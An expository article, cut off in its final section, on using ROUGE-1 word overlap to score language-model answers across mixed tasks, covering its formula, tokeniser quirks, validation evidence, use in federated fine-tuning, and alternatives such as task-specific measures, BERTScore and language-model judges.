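# ROUGE-1 as a single score for language-model answers across different tasks

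## How ROUGE-1 turns an answer and a reference into a number

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A computer program, now usually a language model, writes the answer. The reference is an example of a good reply, stored with the test item. The score runs from 0, when the two texts share no words, to 1, when they contain exactly the same words.

Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California designed ROUGE-1 for grading automatic summaries. Even a simple version of manual grading would have taken more than 3,000 hours for one large annual evaluation. In *ROUGE*, Lin (2004) presented a family of word-counting measures as a substitute, called Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. The "1" means that the measure counts single words, or unigrams. ROUGE-1 is still in everyday use, and Google Cloud includes it in its current evaluation library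 for developers.

Researchers have since used ROUGE-1 for much more than summaries. Those who test one model on many kinds of task often report ROUGE-1 for all of them, so labelling, question answering and writing from data are all scored on the same scale. Whether 0.7 on one task means anything like 0.7 on another is open to dispute, and much of the dispute stems from how the score is calculated.

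### One format for different tasks

A program needs only two pieces of text to compute ROUGE-1: an answer and a reference. *Metric Card for ROUGE*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used version, lists the required inputs as a list of predictions and a list of references, with no field for the task.

Almost any language task fits this format. In a label task, where the model chooses from a fixed set of options, a researcher might ask whether a film review is positive or negative, and the reference is a single word, such as "positive". In a summary task, the model receives a news article and a length limit, and the reference is a person's summary of the same article. For a question such as "When did the museum open?", the reference might be the sentence "The museum opened in 1998". In each case, the program compares the model's answer with the reference.

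However, "positive" is the only right answer to its question, apart from synonyms, while a reference summary is one of many acceptable summaries. Lin, who studied the human-written summaries used in the original tests, accepted that one set of documents can have several very different summaries that are equally valid.

### Counting the shared words

A tokeniser first splits the reference into *m* words and the answer into *n* words. The program then counts the shared words, *c*, by taking the smaller of the two counts for each distinct word. This rule, known as clipping, stops a model from earning extra credit by repeating a word more often than the reference does. Against the reference "The museum opened in 1998", the answer "the the the the the" has one shared word instead of five.

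Three quantities follow from *c*:

- ROUGE-1 precision = *c*/*n*, the share of the answer's words that the reference also has.
- ROUGE-1 recall = *c*/*m*, the share of the reference's words that the answer also has.
- ROUGE-1 F1 = the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which is 2PR/(P + R).

"ROUGE-1" without further qualification means F1 here, as it does in most recent work. The F1 formula simplifies. With P = *c*/*n* and R = *c*/*m*, the numerator 2PR equals 2*c*²/(*mn*) and the denominator P + R equals *c*(*m* + *n*)/(*mn*). Cancelling leaves

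F1 = 2*c*/(*m* + *n*).

ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Every shared word adds the same amount to the score, whether it is "the" or the one fact the question asked for. That amount depends only on the total length of the texts. A match adds 0.2 when both texts have five words and 0.01 when both have a hundred.

Word order does not affect a ROUGE-1 score, which is often harmless. *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Lin and Hovy, 2003), an earlier study of the same idea, gives the example of "United States, Japan, and Taiwan" against "United States, Taiwan, and Japan", which should get full marks. But "the gunman killed police" also scores 1.0 against "police killed the gunman", even though the two sentences disagree about who killed whom.

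Length, by contrast, strongly affects the score. If an answer of *n* words contains the whole *m*-word reference plus other words, all *m* reference words match, so *c* = *m* and the score is 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). With a five-word reference, a fifteen-word answer that includes all of it scores 0.5, and a forty-five-word answer scores 0.2, even if every added word is true and useful. An answer shorter than the reference also loses points, scoring 2*n*/(*m* + *n*) even when all its words match.

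Five answers to the museum question show how these properties combine. The reference is "The museum opened in 1998", so *m* = 5.

| Answer | Words (*n*) | Shared (*c*) | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1998 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The museum opened in 1989 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1998 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| In 1998 the museum opened | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
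| The museum opened in 1998 after four years of building work on the old harbour | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The only wrong answer, with two digits of the year swapped, beats three of the four right ones. Its error costs it one word out of five. "It opened in 1998" is correct, but the pronoun matches nothing and leaves both "the" and "museum" in the reference without a partner. The bare year, which is all that the question asked for, comes last. (In the long answer the second "the" earns nothing, because of clipping.)

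### ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BLEU

Three related measures often appear alongside ROUGE-1. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. BLEU, which researchers at IBM developed for machine translation, averages the precision of sequences of one to four words and penalizes translations shorter than the reference.

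Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for another software version, includes an example where the ROUGE measures differ. For the answer "My name is John" and the reference "Is your name John", ROUGE-1 is 0.75 because three of the four words match. ROUGE-L is 0.5 because at most two of them appear in the same order, and ROUGE-2 is 0.

Most of the evidence on scoring mixed tasks concerns ROUGE-L, not ROUGE-1. ROUGE-L counts only shared words that come in the same order in both texts, so it can never exceed ROUGE-1 when both are computed as F1 on the same words. The two scores are equal when all the shared words come in the same order, as in the museum answers "It opened in 1998" and "The museum opened in 1989", which also score 0.67 and 0.80 on ROUGE-L. They are always equal when the reference is a single word, as most labels are, so findings about ROUGE-L on one-word references apply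 exactly to ROUGE-1. On longer texts, the findings apply only to the extent that the shared words come in a similar order.

### What the software does to the text before counting

The formula needs two lists of words, which the software must first make from the answer and the reference. Many researchers use the Python package rouge-score, which Google wrote to reproduce the results of the original Perl program. Its description, *Python ROUGE Implementation*, lists text normalisation and optional stemming among its functions, and warns that some other Python versions give different results from the original. These differences make it harder to compare scores across papers.

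The package normalises text by converting it to lowercase and replacing every character other than the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with a space. It then splits the text at the spaces. The rule is easiest to read in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*. That code is derived from Lightning AI's version, which imitates rouge-score.

For ordinary English prose this does what a researcher would want: "1998." at the end of a sentence matches "1998" in the middle of one, and "Museum" matches "museum". Elsewhere the rule has odder effects, which follow directly from it:

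- A decimal point splits a number in two. "3.5" becomes "3" and "5", and since order does not count, the answer "5.3" scores 1.0 against it.
- A minus sign disappears, so "-5" and "5" are the same answer. So are "C++" and "C".
- An accented letter breaks a word. "São Paulo" becomes the three words "s", "o" and "paulo", and the unaccented spelling "Sao Paulo" scores 0.4 against it.
- A text consisting only of symbols has no words left. OpenMMLab's code returns 0 whenever either text is empty, even if the two were identical before normalisation.

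The rule removes all letters from non-Latin alphabets. In *ROUGE score problem*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user compared two Arabic greetings that differ by one added word, and every ROUGE score was 0. Splitting the greetings at the spaces gives four words in one and five in the other, with four shared, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.89. A reply traced the fault to the tokeniser's a-to-z rule and suggested adding Arabic letters to it, though another user who tried this on Persian text still got zeros. Hugging Face's version lets researchers supply a different tokeniser and recommends this for languages in non-Latin scripts. An adaptation of the package, *multilingual rouge*, removes only punctuation and adds word-splitting and stemming tools for a range of languages. Without such a change, the standard package scores Arabic text only on any digits and English names it contains.

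Researchers can turn on stemming, which strips common endings such as "-ing" and the plural "-s", so that "opening" and "opened" count as the same word. Hugging Face and Lightning AI leave it off by default. The original program could also remove stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", but Google's package can't. The original list had about 600 entries, including some that were unsuitable for certain tasks, such as numbers and the names of days and months. It also had no clear licence for redistribution.

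Finally, a test item may have several references. Lin scores the answer against each reference separately and keeps the best result. Lightning AI's software does the same by default but can average the scores instead. Adding "It opened in 1998" as a second reference for the museum question would raise that answer's score from 0.67 to 1.0, while the answer with the wrong year would still score 0.80. Few datasets outside summarisation and translation have more than one or two references per item, so this remedy is often unavailable.

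### What Lin validated in 2004

The arithmetic alone gives no reason to trust the score. The reason that researchers usually cite is Lin's comparison of ROUGE with human grades.

The grades came from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's annual evaluation of summarisation systems. Lin used the data from 2001, 2002 and 2003. The systems summarised single news documents or sets of documents on one topic, to a fixed length between 10 and 400 words. Assessors went through a human-written summary unit by unit and recorded how much of each unit's content the system's summary covered. Multiplying the numbers of systems and summaries gives nearly 19,000 graded summaries.

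For each task, Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores and its human grades, then computed Pearson's correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation is 1 when the pairs of averages lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The figures below are for ROUGE-1 with several references per item.

| Task | Year | Systems | Graded summaries per system | Correlation, all words | Correlation, stopwords removed |
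|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single document, 100 words | 2001 | 12 | 149 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Single document, 100 words | 2002 | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Single document, 10 words | 2003 | 14 | 624 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Several documents, 10 words | 2002 | 6 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Several documents, 50 words | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Several documents, 50 words | 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
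| Several documents, 100 words | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Several documents, 100 words | 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Several documents, 100 words | 2003 | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Several documents, 200 words | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Several documents, 200 words | 2002 | 10 | 59 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Several documents, 400 words | 2001 | 14 | 29 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

ROUGE-1 compared best with its rivals on the headline-length summaries of 2003, where its correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 depending on the settings, while ROUGE-2's ranged from 0.75 to 0.77. This is the most encouraging result for using ROUGE-1 on short answers, and it comes from the largest sample in the study. ROUGE-1's correlation was weaker on the other 10-word task, which used sets of documents, but that task included only six systems.

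The results are less consistent for longer summaries of several documents. With stopwords included, the two correlations for 50-word summaries fall below the level that Lin gives for statistical significance with that number of systems. Removing stopwords recovers most of the lost correlation. But rouge-score has no option to remove them, so most people now run ROUGE-1 without the setting that gave it many of its better results.

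Lin's ROUGE-1 also differed slightly from today's. It measured only recall, *c*/*m*, as the "recall-oriented" in its name suggests. F1 equals recall multiplied by 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). When every system writes to the same length, that factor hardly varies, so recall and F1 rank the systems similarly. The DUC tasks fixed the length, but tests of language models on mixed tasks often don't, so a model that writes long answers can have high recall and a low F1.

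The systems of the time also differed from language models. Lin and Hovy found a rank correlation of 0.99 between unigram overlap and human grades on the single-document task of 2001. They suggested that the measure worked so well because most of the systems copied whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences are grammatical and usually true to the source, so the main thing left to grade is the choice of content, and shared words are a fair guide to that. A language model writes its own sentences and can get a year wrong in otherwise perfect wording. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) similarly objects that the early validations took place in a substantially different setting from the one in which researchers now develop and evaluate summarisers.

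Lin's 2004 correlations cover only summaries, not labels, answers to questions or text written from data. Human judges graded how much of a reference summary's content each summary covered, which is similar to what ROUGE-1 counts. Lin also cites some early support from translation, where Melamed and colleagues found that an F-measure on single words estimated translation quality as well as BLEU did. The correlations are no evidence for or against using ROUGE-1 on the other tasks for which researchers now report it.

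### Agreement on systems and agreement on single answers

Lin's correlations are also all system-level, meaning they are computed from each system's average ROUGE score and average human grade. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, consider both this and a second kind of agreement, here called item-level correlation. To compute it, a researcher correlates the ROUGE scores of all the systems' answers to one test item with the human grades of those answers, repeats this for every item, and averages the results. System-level correlation is relevant to deciding which of several models is better overall, while item-level correlation is relevant to deciding which of two answers to the same question is better.

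A measure can score systems accurately but individual items poorly, because averaging over many items cancels random errors. In a companion study, *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin (2004) drew random samples from the single-document summaries of 2001 and recomputed the system-level correlation for each sample size. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the human grades was 0.02 with one summary per system, 0.60 with 31, and 0.83 with 136. After allowing for sampling error, Lin needed 86 documents to establish a significant correlation with a single reference. Lin concluded that one reference per item is enough to compare systems if the sample is large, but that diagnosing individual summaries would require several.

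Part of the noise came from the human grades. In the 2001 single-document task, assessors who rated the same pair of texts more than once agreed with their own earlier rating only about 82% of the time.

Averaging does not cancel errors that are all in the same direction. For example, two models might answer many questions like the one about the museum. Model A is always right but phrases half of its answers as "It opened in 1998", so its average is (1.0 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. Model B always uses the reference's phrasing but gets the year wrong half the time, so its average is (1.0 + 0.80)/2, or 0.90. The less accurate model ranks higher, and adding more questions would only make that ranking more stable.

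Even among summarisers, a high system-level correlation is weak evidence that ROUGE-1 can correctly rank systems with similar scores. The systems in such studies usually range from poor to good, and a crude measure can tell those apart. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, used human grades for 16 summarisers in one dataset and 25 in another, and looked separately at pairs of systems with similar scores. When two systems' ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than 0.5 points on a scale of 100 (0.005 on the scale from 0 to 1), their ROUGE-1 ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking. The conference papers that the three researchers surveyed reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on the same collection of news articles.

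## The case for one overlap score on every task

To measure how well a model follows instructions, researchers have to test it on many kinds of task. They can use a different measure for each kind, such as accuracy for labels and a summary measure for summaries, or one overlap score for everything. The fullest arguments for a single score come from researchers who use ROUGE-L, while ROUGE-1 has spread mainly through a branch of research where people tend to use it without justifying the choice.

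### Super-NaturalInstructions and its choice of ROUGE-L

An influential early example is Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, which Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built with the help of 88 contributors. Each task has written instructions, and each item has an input text and a list of acceptable outputs. The team wanted to find out whether a model trained on some of the tasks could do others by reading the instructions, so they held back 154 tasks from training. These fall into 12 categories, from deciding whether one sentence follows from another to correcting grammar.

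Wang and colleagues said they reported ROUGE-L as the overall result because the tasks were very diverse and the model wrote its answers freely. They wanted a measure that gives partial credit and works on almost any text.

Wang and colleagues also explained why they did not use rank classification, which earlier teams had used for label tasks. In rank classification, the tester gives the model a list of options and takes the one the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The tester must therefore know the options in advance. Wang and colleagues wanted a test that assumed nothing about the particular task, and they considered free writing a more realistic measure of how a model performs on tasks it has never seen.

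They backed the choice with a human evaluation. Crowdworkers compared a model's answers with the references on ten items from each of 60 English tasks, and could call a tie. The model earned a point whenever the worker rated its answer at least as good as the reference. Across several models, the share of points earned correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998. This is a system-level correlation, and the models in the study were far apart. Their ROUGE-L scores on the English tasks ranged from 30.2 (out of 100) for a model with no instruction training to 62.0 for the team's own model. The result is good evidence that ROUGE-L can separate weak models from strong ones across a broad mix of tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can separate two models with similar scores.

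The team separately checked ROUGE-L against accuracy on label tasks, with encouraging results. Their appendix still lists exact match instead of ROUGE-L as the metric for six of the 12 categories, including entailment and coreference. They also warned that ROUGE-L could mislead on rewriting and error correction, where a model can score well by copying its input. They defended ROUGE-L as a good proxy for a model's overall performance, which is a narrower claim than saying it suits every task.

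Later researchers used the measure for similar purposes. In *Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction*, Nadkarni, Wang and Smith (2024) described ROUGE-L and exact match as the two measures commonly used to test instruction-trained models on a broad range of tasks. (Two of the three had worked on Super-NaturalInstructions.) They added that both measures need only the text a model writes, so they also work for commercial models such as GPT-4, whose internal workings outsiders can't see.

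### ROUGE-1 in federated fine-tuning

ROUGE-1 is common in research on federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals or banks, adapt a language model together without pooling their private data. Each organisation, called a client, trains a small add-on to the model on its own data and sends only the add-on to a central server, which combines the add-ons and sends the result back. Clients' data may differ greatly, and researchers often simulate this by giving each client a different task.

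*Dual-Personalizing Adapter for Federated Foundation Models* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2024) uses ROUGE-1 on every task to test FedDPA, a method in which each client keeps one add-on for its own task and another that it shares with all the clients. The paper's two benchmarks are built from the Flan collection, which contains over 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions with text answers. Each benchmark has eight clients with one task each, and each task has 300 training and 200 test items.

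| Type of answer | Tasks in benchmark 1 | Tasks in benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A choice from fixed or given options | Paraphrase detection, entailment, linguistic acceptability, word disambiguation, coreference, question classification | Paraphrase detection, commonsense, entailment, reading comprehension, sentiment, open-domain question answering |
| Text that the model has to compose or edit | Data-to-text, restoring punctuation | Summarisation, restoring the spaces between words |

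Three-quarters of the tasks therefore require a choice. Yang and colleagues turned all the tasks into text. In one coreference item, for example, the model has to identify who "he" is in a sentence about a father and his son. The item lists the two options, and the reference is "His son". ROUGE-1 is the only measure of answer quality in the paper, which introduces it in one short sentence and gives no reason for using it. They probably chose it because every task already had the same format and training objective, so using the same measure was the natural next step. Some of the paper's graphs label the average ROUGE-1 score as "accuracy".

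Papers from 2026 continue the practice. *FLAME* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a federated method on four benchmarks. One has 12 clients and four tasks, including HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text, and Sentiment140, where it labels tweets as positive or negative. The researchers treated these as classification tasks and reported accuracy. The other three benchmarks have eight clients each and combine HellaSwag and Sentiment140 with data-to-text and punctuation tasks. For these benchmarks, the researchers treated every task as text generation and reported ROUGE-1. The main results table puts both measures under one heading, "Acc / R-1". It isn't possible to tell from these results how much the choice of measure matters, because the base model and the mix of tasks also changed.

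*FedTreeLoRA* (2026) similarly reports accuracy on a set of label tasks where the model has an output layer for labels, and ROUGE-1 on Flan tasks. In both papers, the measure depends on how the researchers set up the model's output, and the same dataset can be scored with either one.

*Breaking the Structural Identity* (2026) applies ROUGE-1 to restoring spaces, writing a sentence from given words, identifying sentiment, and choosing the ending of a story. It describes all four as generation tasks and compares methods by their average score, which is 71.95 for the new method and 70.77 for the best rival. Researchers haven't settled on one variant, however. *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026) reports ROUGE-L for a similar mix of tasks, including coreference, entailment and data-to-text.

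### What a single overlap score offers

The most obvious advantage of scoring every task with ROUGE-1 is a common scale. Scores from eight tasks with eight different measures can't be meaningfully averaged. With ROUGE-1, they fit in one table with an average, and readers can quickly see which method did best. A fixed measure also gives researchers less freedom to choose, for each task, the measure that makes their own method look best.

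ROUGE-1 gives partial credit, which is useful when a correct answer differs slightly from the reference. If the reference is "His son", the answer "the son" has an exact-match score of 0 but a ROUGE-1 of 0.5, and "son" alone scores 0.67. The wrong answer "the father" scores 0, but "his father", which is also wrong, scores 0.5 because it shares the word "his" with the reference.

ROUGE-1 doesn't need a list of labels. That saves work when a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, and it allows one program to also score tasks without such a list, like summarisation.

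Cost is another argument for ROUGE-1. Yang and colleagues tested each of eight clients' models on all eight clients' tasks. With 1,600 test items, that comes to 12,800 answers for each method, before any repeats with different settings. Most academic groups could not afford to pay people to grade that many answers. A language model could grade them, but that would still cost much more than counting words.

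Finally, ROUGE-1 always gives the same two texts the same score, as long as the software and settings don't change. This matters most when researchers are studying variation. For example, if they want to measure how much a model's answers change when a user rewords the question, a grader whose own scores vary would add noise to that measurement.

### The argument against rank classification

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, studied that kind of variation, and gives the most detailed defence of using an overlap score on label tasks. This master's thesis from the University of Potsdam asks whether training can make a model less sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Sadrieh trained four models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with between 5 and 15 differently worded instructions. The test tasks include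 entailment, coreference and commonsense choices. Earlier researchers had scored the same benchmark by rank classification, so keeping that measure would have been easy. Sadrieh made ROUGE-L the main measure instead, for four reasons:

- People don't use models that way. In rank classification the model only has to put given options in order, whereas a model in everyday use has to produce an answer without a list of candidates.
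- Rank classification can hide sensitivity to wording. The correct option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others, even if rewording the instruction changes what the model would actually write, or whether it follows the instruction at all.
- Capable models soon approach the maximum score, which leaves little room for differences between training methods to show.
- Many of the training and validation tasks, such as summarisation, have no fixed set of answers, so rank classification can't score them.

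Sadrieh reported both measures on the test tasks, and the results fit the second and third reasons. Under rank classification, the gap between the best and worst wording shrank for all four models, and most training methods became statistically indistinguishable for the largest Qwen model.

Larger gaps don't prove that ROUGE-L is more accurate, though. Some of the extra spread could come from harmless differences in phrasing. If the reference is "yes", a model that writes "the answer is yes" scores 0.4 on both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, even though the answer is correct. This may not have been a serious problem in the thesis, since Sadrieh inspected samples of the trained models' answers by hand and found them consistently in the right format. It would be a bigger problem for a model without that training.

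The first three reasons favor scoring the model's written answer over comparing option probabilities, so they also support exact match. The case for overlap over exact match is that it gives partial credit and can score tasks with no fixed set of answers. That case is weak for a benchmark with only label tasks, such as Sadrieh's test set, but stronger for a mixture like Yang and colleagues', where exact match would give almost every summary a zero.

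### Overlap as a guide to quality on open-ended instructions

So far the case is mostly about convenience and realism. Evidence that overlap tracks quality across many kinds of requests would strengthen it, and the best such evidence concerns BLEU, the measure from machine translation. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with reward models, which are language models trained on many human judgements to predict which answer people will prefer.

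The comparison used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see two models' answers and pick the better one. These prompts have no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write them. They then scored both answers against the references and checked how often the user's preferred answer had the higher BLEU score. Random guessing would match the user's choice about half the time.

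| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

(For a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives 75.6% in one place and 77.6% in another.)

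BLEU comes close to the reward models when its references are good, but with a weak reference it does worse than choosing the longer answer. The reference's length also matters. Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's, and agreement fell as the difference in length grew. The researchers suggest that a long reference contains so many unmatched phrases that they obscure the difference between the two answers.

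Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, BLEU scored each against a reference, and the training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The 5,000 training prompts were those on which an untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores, out of a pool of 50,000 that mostly involved writing. For comparison, the team trained other copies with the smaller reward model in place of BLEU, and others by simply imitating the references. A language-model judge then graded all of them on four benchmarks of difficult requests. These are the average scores:

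| Starting model | Before this training | Imitating references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

For the larger Qwen model, training with BLEU produced almost 90% of the improvement that training with the reward model did. Random rewards raised the same model's score by only one point, so the gain came from the overlap. For the smaller Qwen model, BLEU produced about 60% of the improvement, and for Llama, simple imitation did best. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, shown in random order and without knowing which model wrote each answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as good or better in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

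This is a surprisingly good result for such a crude measure, since a model trained to maximise word overlap might easily have learned to produce plausible-looking strings of common phrases. BLEU worked well as a training target, which is a harder test of a measure than using it only for evaluation.

It is less certain how far the result supports ROUGE-1 on mixed tasks. The researchers found that ROUGE-L agreed with users about as well as BLEU did, but they did not report ROUGE-1 separately. Like BLEU, ROUGE-1 penalises answers that are too short or too long, and BLEU's high agreement depended on this. But ROUGE-1 ignores word order, which could matter in long answers.

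The references are a bigger obstacle. BLEU did well when the references were detailed answers from some of the strongest models of the time, but federated benchmarks use the original dataset's answer, which may be a single word or a short headline. BLEU also agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because there are many ways to write the same expression.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

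Supporters of a single score often say it makes results comparable across tasks. "Comparable" can mean that researchers used the same procedure, that the score ranks systems correctly on each task, or that a given score means the same thing on every task. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

Using the same procedure for every task is the easiest kind of consistency to achieve. ROUGE-1 applies one formula to every answer, so the procedure is the same as long as the tokeniser, stemming and other settings don't change. This makes an experiment reproducible and stops researchers from picking measures to suit their results, but it does not show whether the formula rewards good answers.

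A researcher who claims that ROUGE-1 ranks systems correctly has to compare it with human judgement or a trusted measure, and the result may differ from task to task. Wang and colleagues' 0.998 correlation supports this claim for ROUGE-L on a broad mix of tasks, though only for models that are far apart. Sadrieh adds that ROUGE-L ranked the training methods in much the same order on a second set of tasks. This shows that ROUGE-L is consistent, but a measure with a steady bias would be consistent too. The agreement Chang and colleagues found also concerns ranking, because they always compared two answers to the same prompt against the same reference.

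The claim that a given score means the same thing on every task has no such support, and some of the measure's defenders reject it. Sadrieh declined to compare average ROUGE-L between the two sets of tasks because a freely written summary will score lower than a one-word coreference answer for purely mechanical reasons. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a model asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages gave the right figure of 6.1 billion, but its BLEU score was only 0.18. The worse answer scored 0.10, so the order is right, but an average of 0.18 on a sentiment task would mean that the model was nearly always wrong.

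An average across tasks requires only part of this last claim, that a gain of 0.01 is worth the same on every task. Typical scores can still differ between tasks. If every system scores 0.4 lower on summaries than on coreference, their order stays the same.

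## The case for task-specific measures and for language-model judges

Some critics of a single overlap score argue that success means something different on each task, so each task needs its own measure. Others accept one method for every task but want it to grade what an answer means instead of which words it contains. Researchers can also combine the two approaches, for instance by scoring labels on accuracy and using a language model to grade free text.

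### Measures that fit the task

In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Ehud Reiter describes a master's student whose summaries had good ROUGE scores but serious flaws, including many invented facts. The student was following standard practice. Reiter cites a survey in which Gehrmann and colleagues found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used only ROUGE. Yet he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in the real world.

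Reiter's main counter-evidence comes from Francesco Moramarco and colleagues. Their systems summarised consultations between doctors and patients, and doctors corrected the summaries before release. The researchers recorded how long the corrections took and how many mistakes the summaries contained, then tested how well automatic measures predicted both. All seven versions of ROUGE did worse than edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Edit distance itself had a correlation of only 0.55 with correction time when the reference was a human-written note. Reiter thinks a useful measure should have a correlation of at least 0.7, and ideally 0.85, with high-quality human evaluation.

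Lin's 2004 correlations, many of them above 0.7, don't refute this objection, because Lin's assessors graded how much of a reference summary's content each system covered. A summary can cover most of the right content and still contain an error that a doctor has to find and fix. It makes sense that edit distance did best, since the doctors' task was editing. Reiter concludes that summaries for different uses probably need different kinds of evaluation, with far more human grading. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to other tasks. PARENT, for example, checks text generated from data against both the data and the reference.

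ROUGE-1 is common in federated fine-tuning, but the field also has a benchmark, *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025), that uses separate measures for each domain. It covers 26 models fine-tuned in four domains.

| Domain | Average length of a training answer | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 677 characters | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | Accuracy |
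| Finance | 9 characters | Sentiment of financial reports and social media posts | Accuracy |
| Medicine | 349 characters | Multiple-choice medical questions | Accuracy |
| Coding | 197 characters | Writing short programs | Pass@1, the share of programs that are correct at the first attempt |

Coding is the clearest case for a separate measure. If the reference contains the line "return a + b" and the model writes "return a - b", the standard ROUGE tokeniser deletes both operators, so the two lines get a ROUGE-1 score of 1.0. Running the program would expose the error.

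Gao and colleagues also report results separately for each domain, which shows differences that don't appear in an overall average. Among 13 instruction-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B ranked first on general language, with 64.5%, and twelfth on finance, with 37.2%.

However, FlowerTune never scores the prose that its general-language and medical models learn to write, which is the hardest case. Their training answers are mostly prose, but their tests are multiple-choice. Accuracy can also be misleading. The base version of Llama3.1-8B scored 0.33% on the general questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model almost certainly wrote answers that the scoring program could not match to any option, so the score reflects format more than knowledge. Gao and colleagues also did not compare their measures with an overlap score, so although FlowerTune shows that a federated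 benchmark can use separate measures, it does not show that they would change which method wins.

### BERTScore and similarity between words

To grade meaning, a measure has to account for different words that express the same thing. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces ROUGE-1's yes-or-no match with a degree of similarity. The language model BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of each answer word and each reference word. This similarity is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

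With *s*(*i*, *j*) for the similarity between answer word *i* and reference word *j*, the score has the same three parts as ROUGE-1:

- Precision = the average, over the *n* answer words, of the highest *s*(*i*, *j*) that each one has with any reference word.
- Recall = the average, over the *m* reference words, of the highest *s*(*i*, *j*) that each one has with any answer word.
- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two.

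If *s* were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, BERTScore's precision and recall would equal ROUGE-1's *c*/*n* and *c*/*m*, except that BERTScore does not clip the counts of repeated words.

BERTScore can therefore give credit for "inexpensive" when the reference has "cheap". But words with different meanings can have similar vectors, especially if they appear in similar contexts. "1998" and "1989" are both years, so the wrong answer to the museum question would probably still score almost as high as the right one.

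*Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of language models on Greek exam questions, shows that BERTScore does little to separate good answers from bad ones. The models' average BERTScores all fell between 64% and 71%. On one set of exams, Llama-8B scored 66% by BERTScore but 31% according to a language-model judge. On the other set, Gemma-4-26B scored 69% by BERTScore and 83% according to the judge. One completely wrong mathematics answer got a BERTScore of 0.70, while the judge gave it 0. The judge also made mistakes, sometimes awarding a quarter of the marks for effort alone.

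### How a language-model judge grades an answer

A language-model judge can use the same stored references as ROUGE-1. A program inserts the question, the reference and the model's answer into a prompt that explains how to grade. The judge replies with a verdict, often after a short explanation, and the program extracts the verdict and converts it into a number.

The prompt determines what counts as correct. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, use three prompts from earlier papers:

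- The MAGMA prompt asks for a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, with partial credit for incomplete answers.
- The Nemori prompt asks for "CORRECT" or "WRONG" and tells the judge to be generous.
- The SimpleMem prompt asks for 1 or 0, and accepts rounded numbers and dates that are one or two days out.

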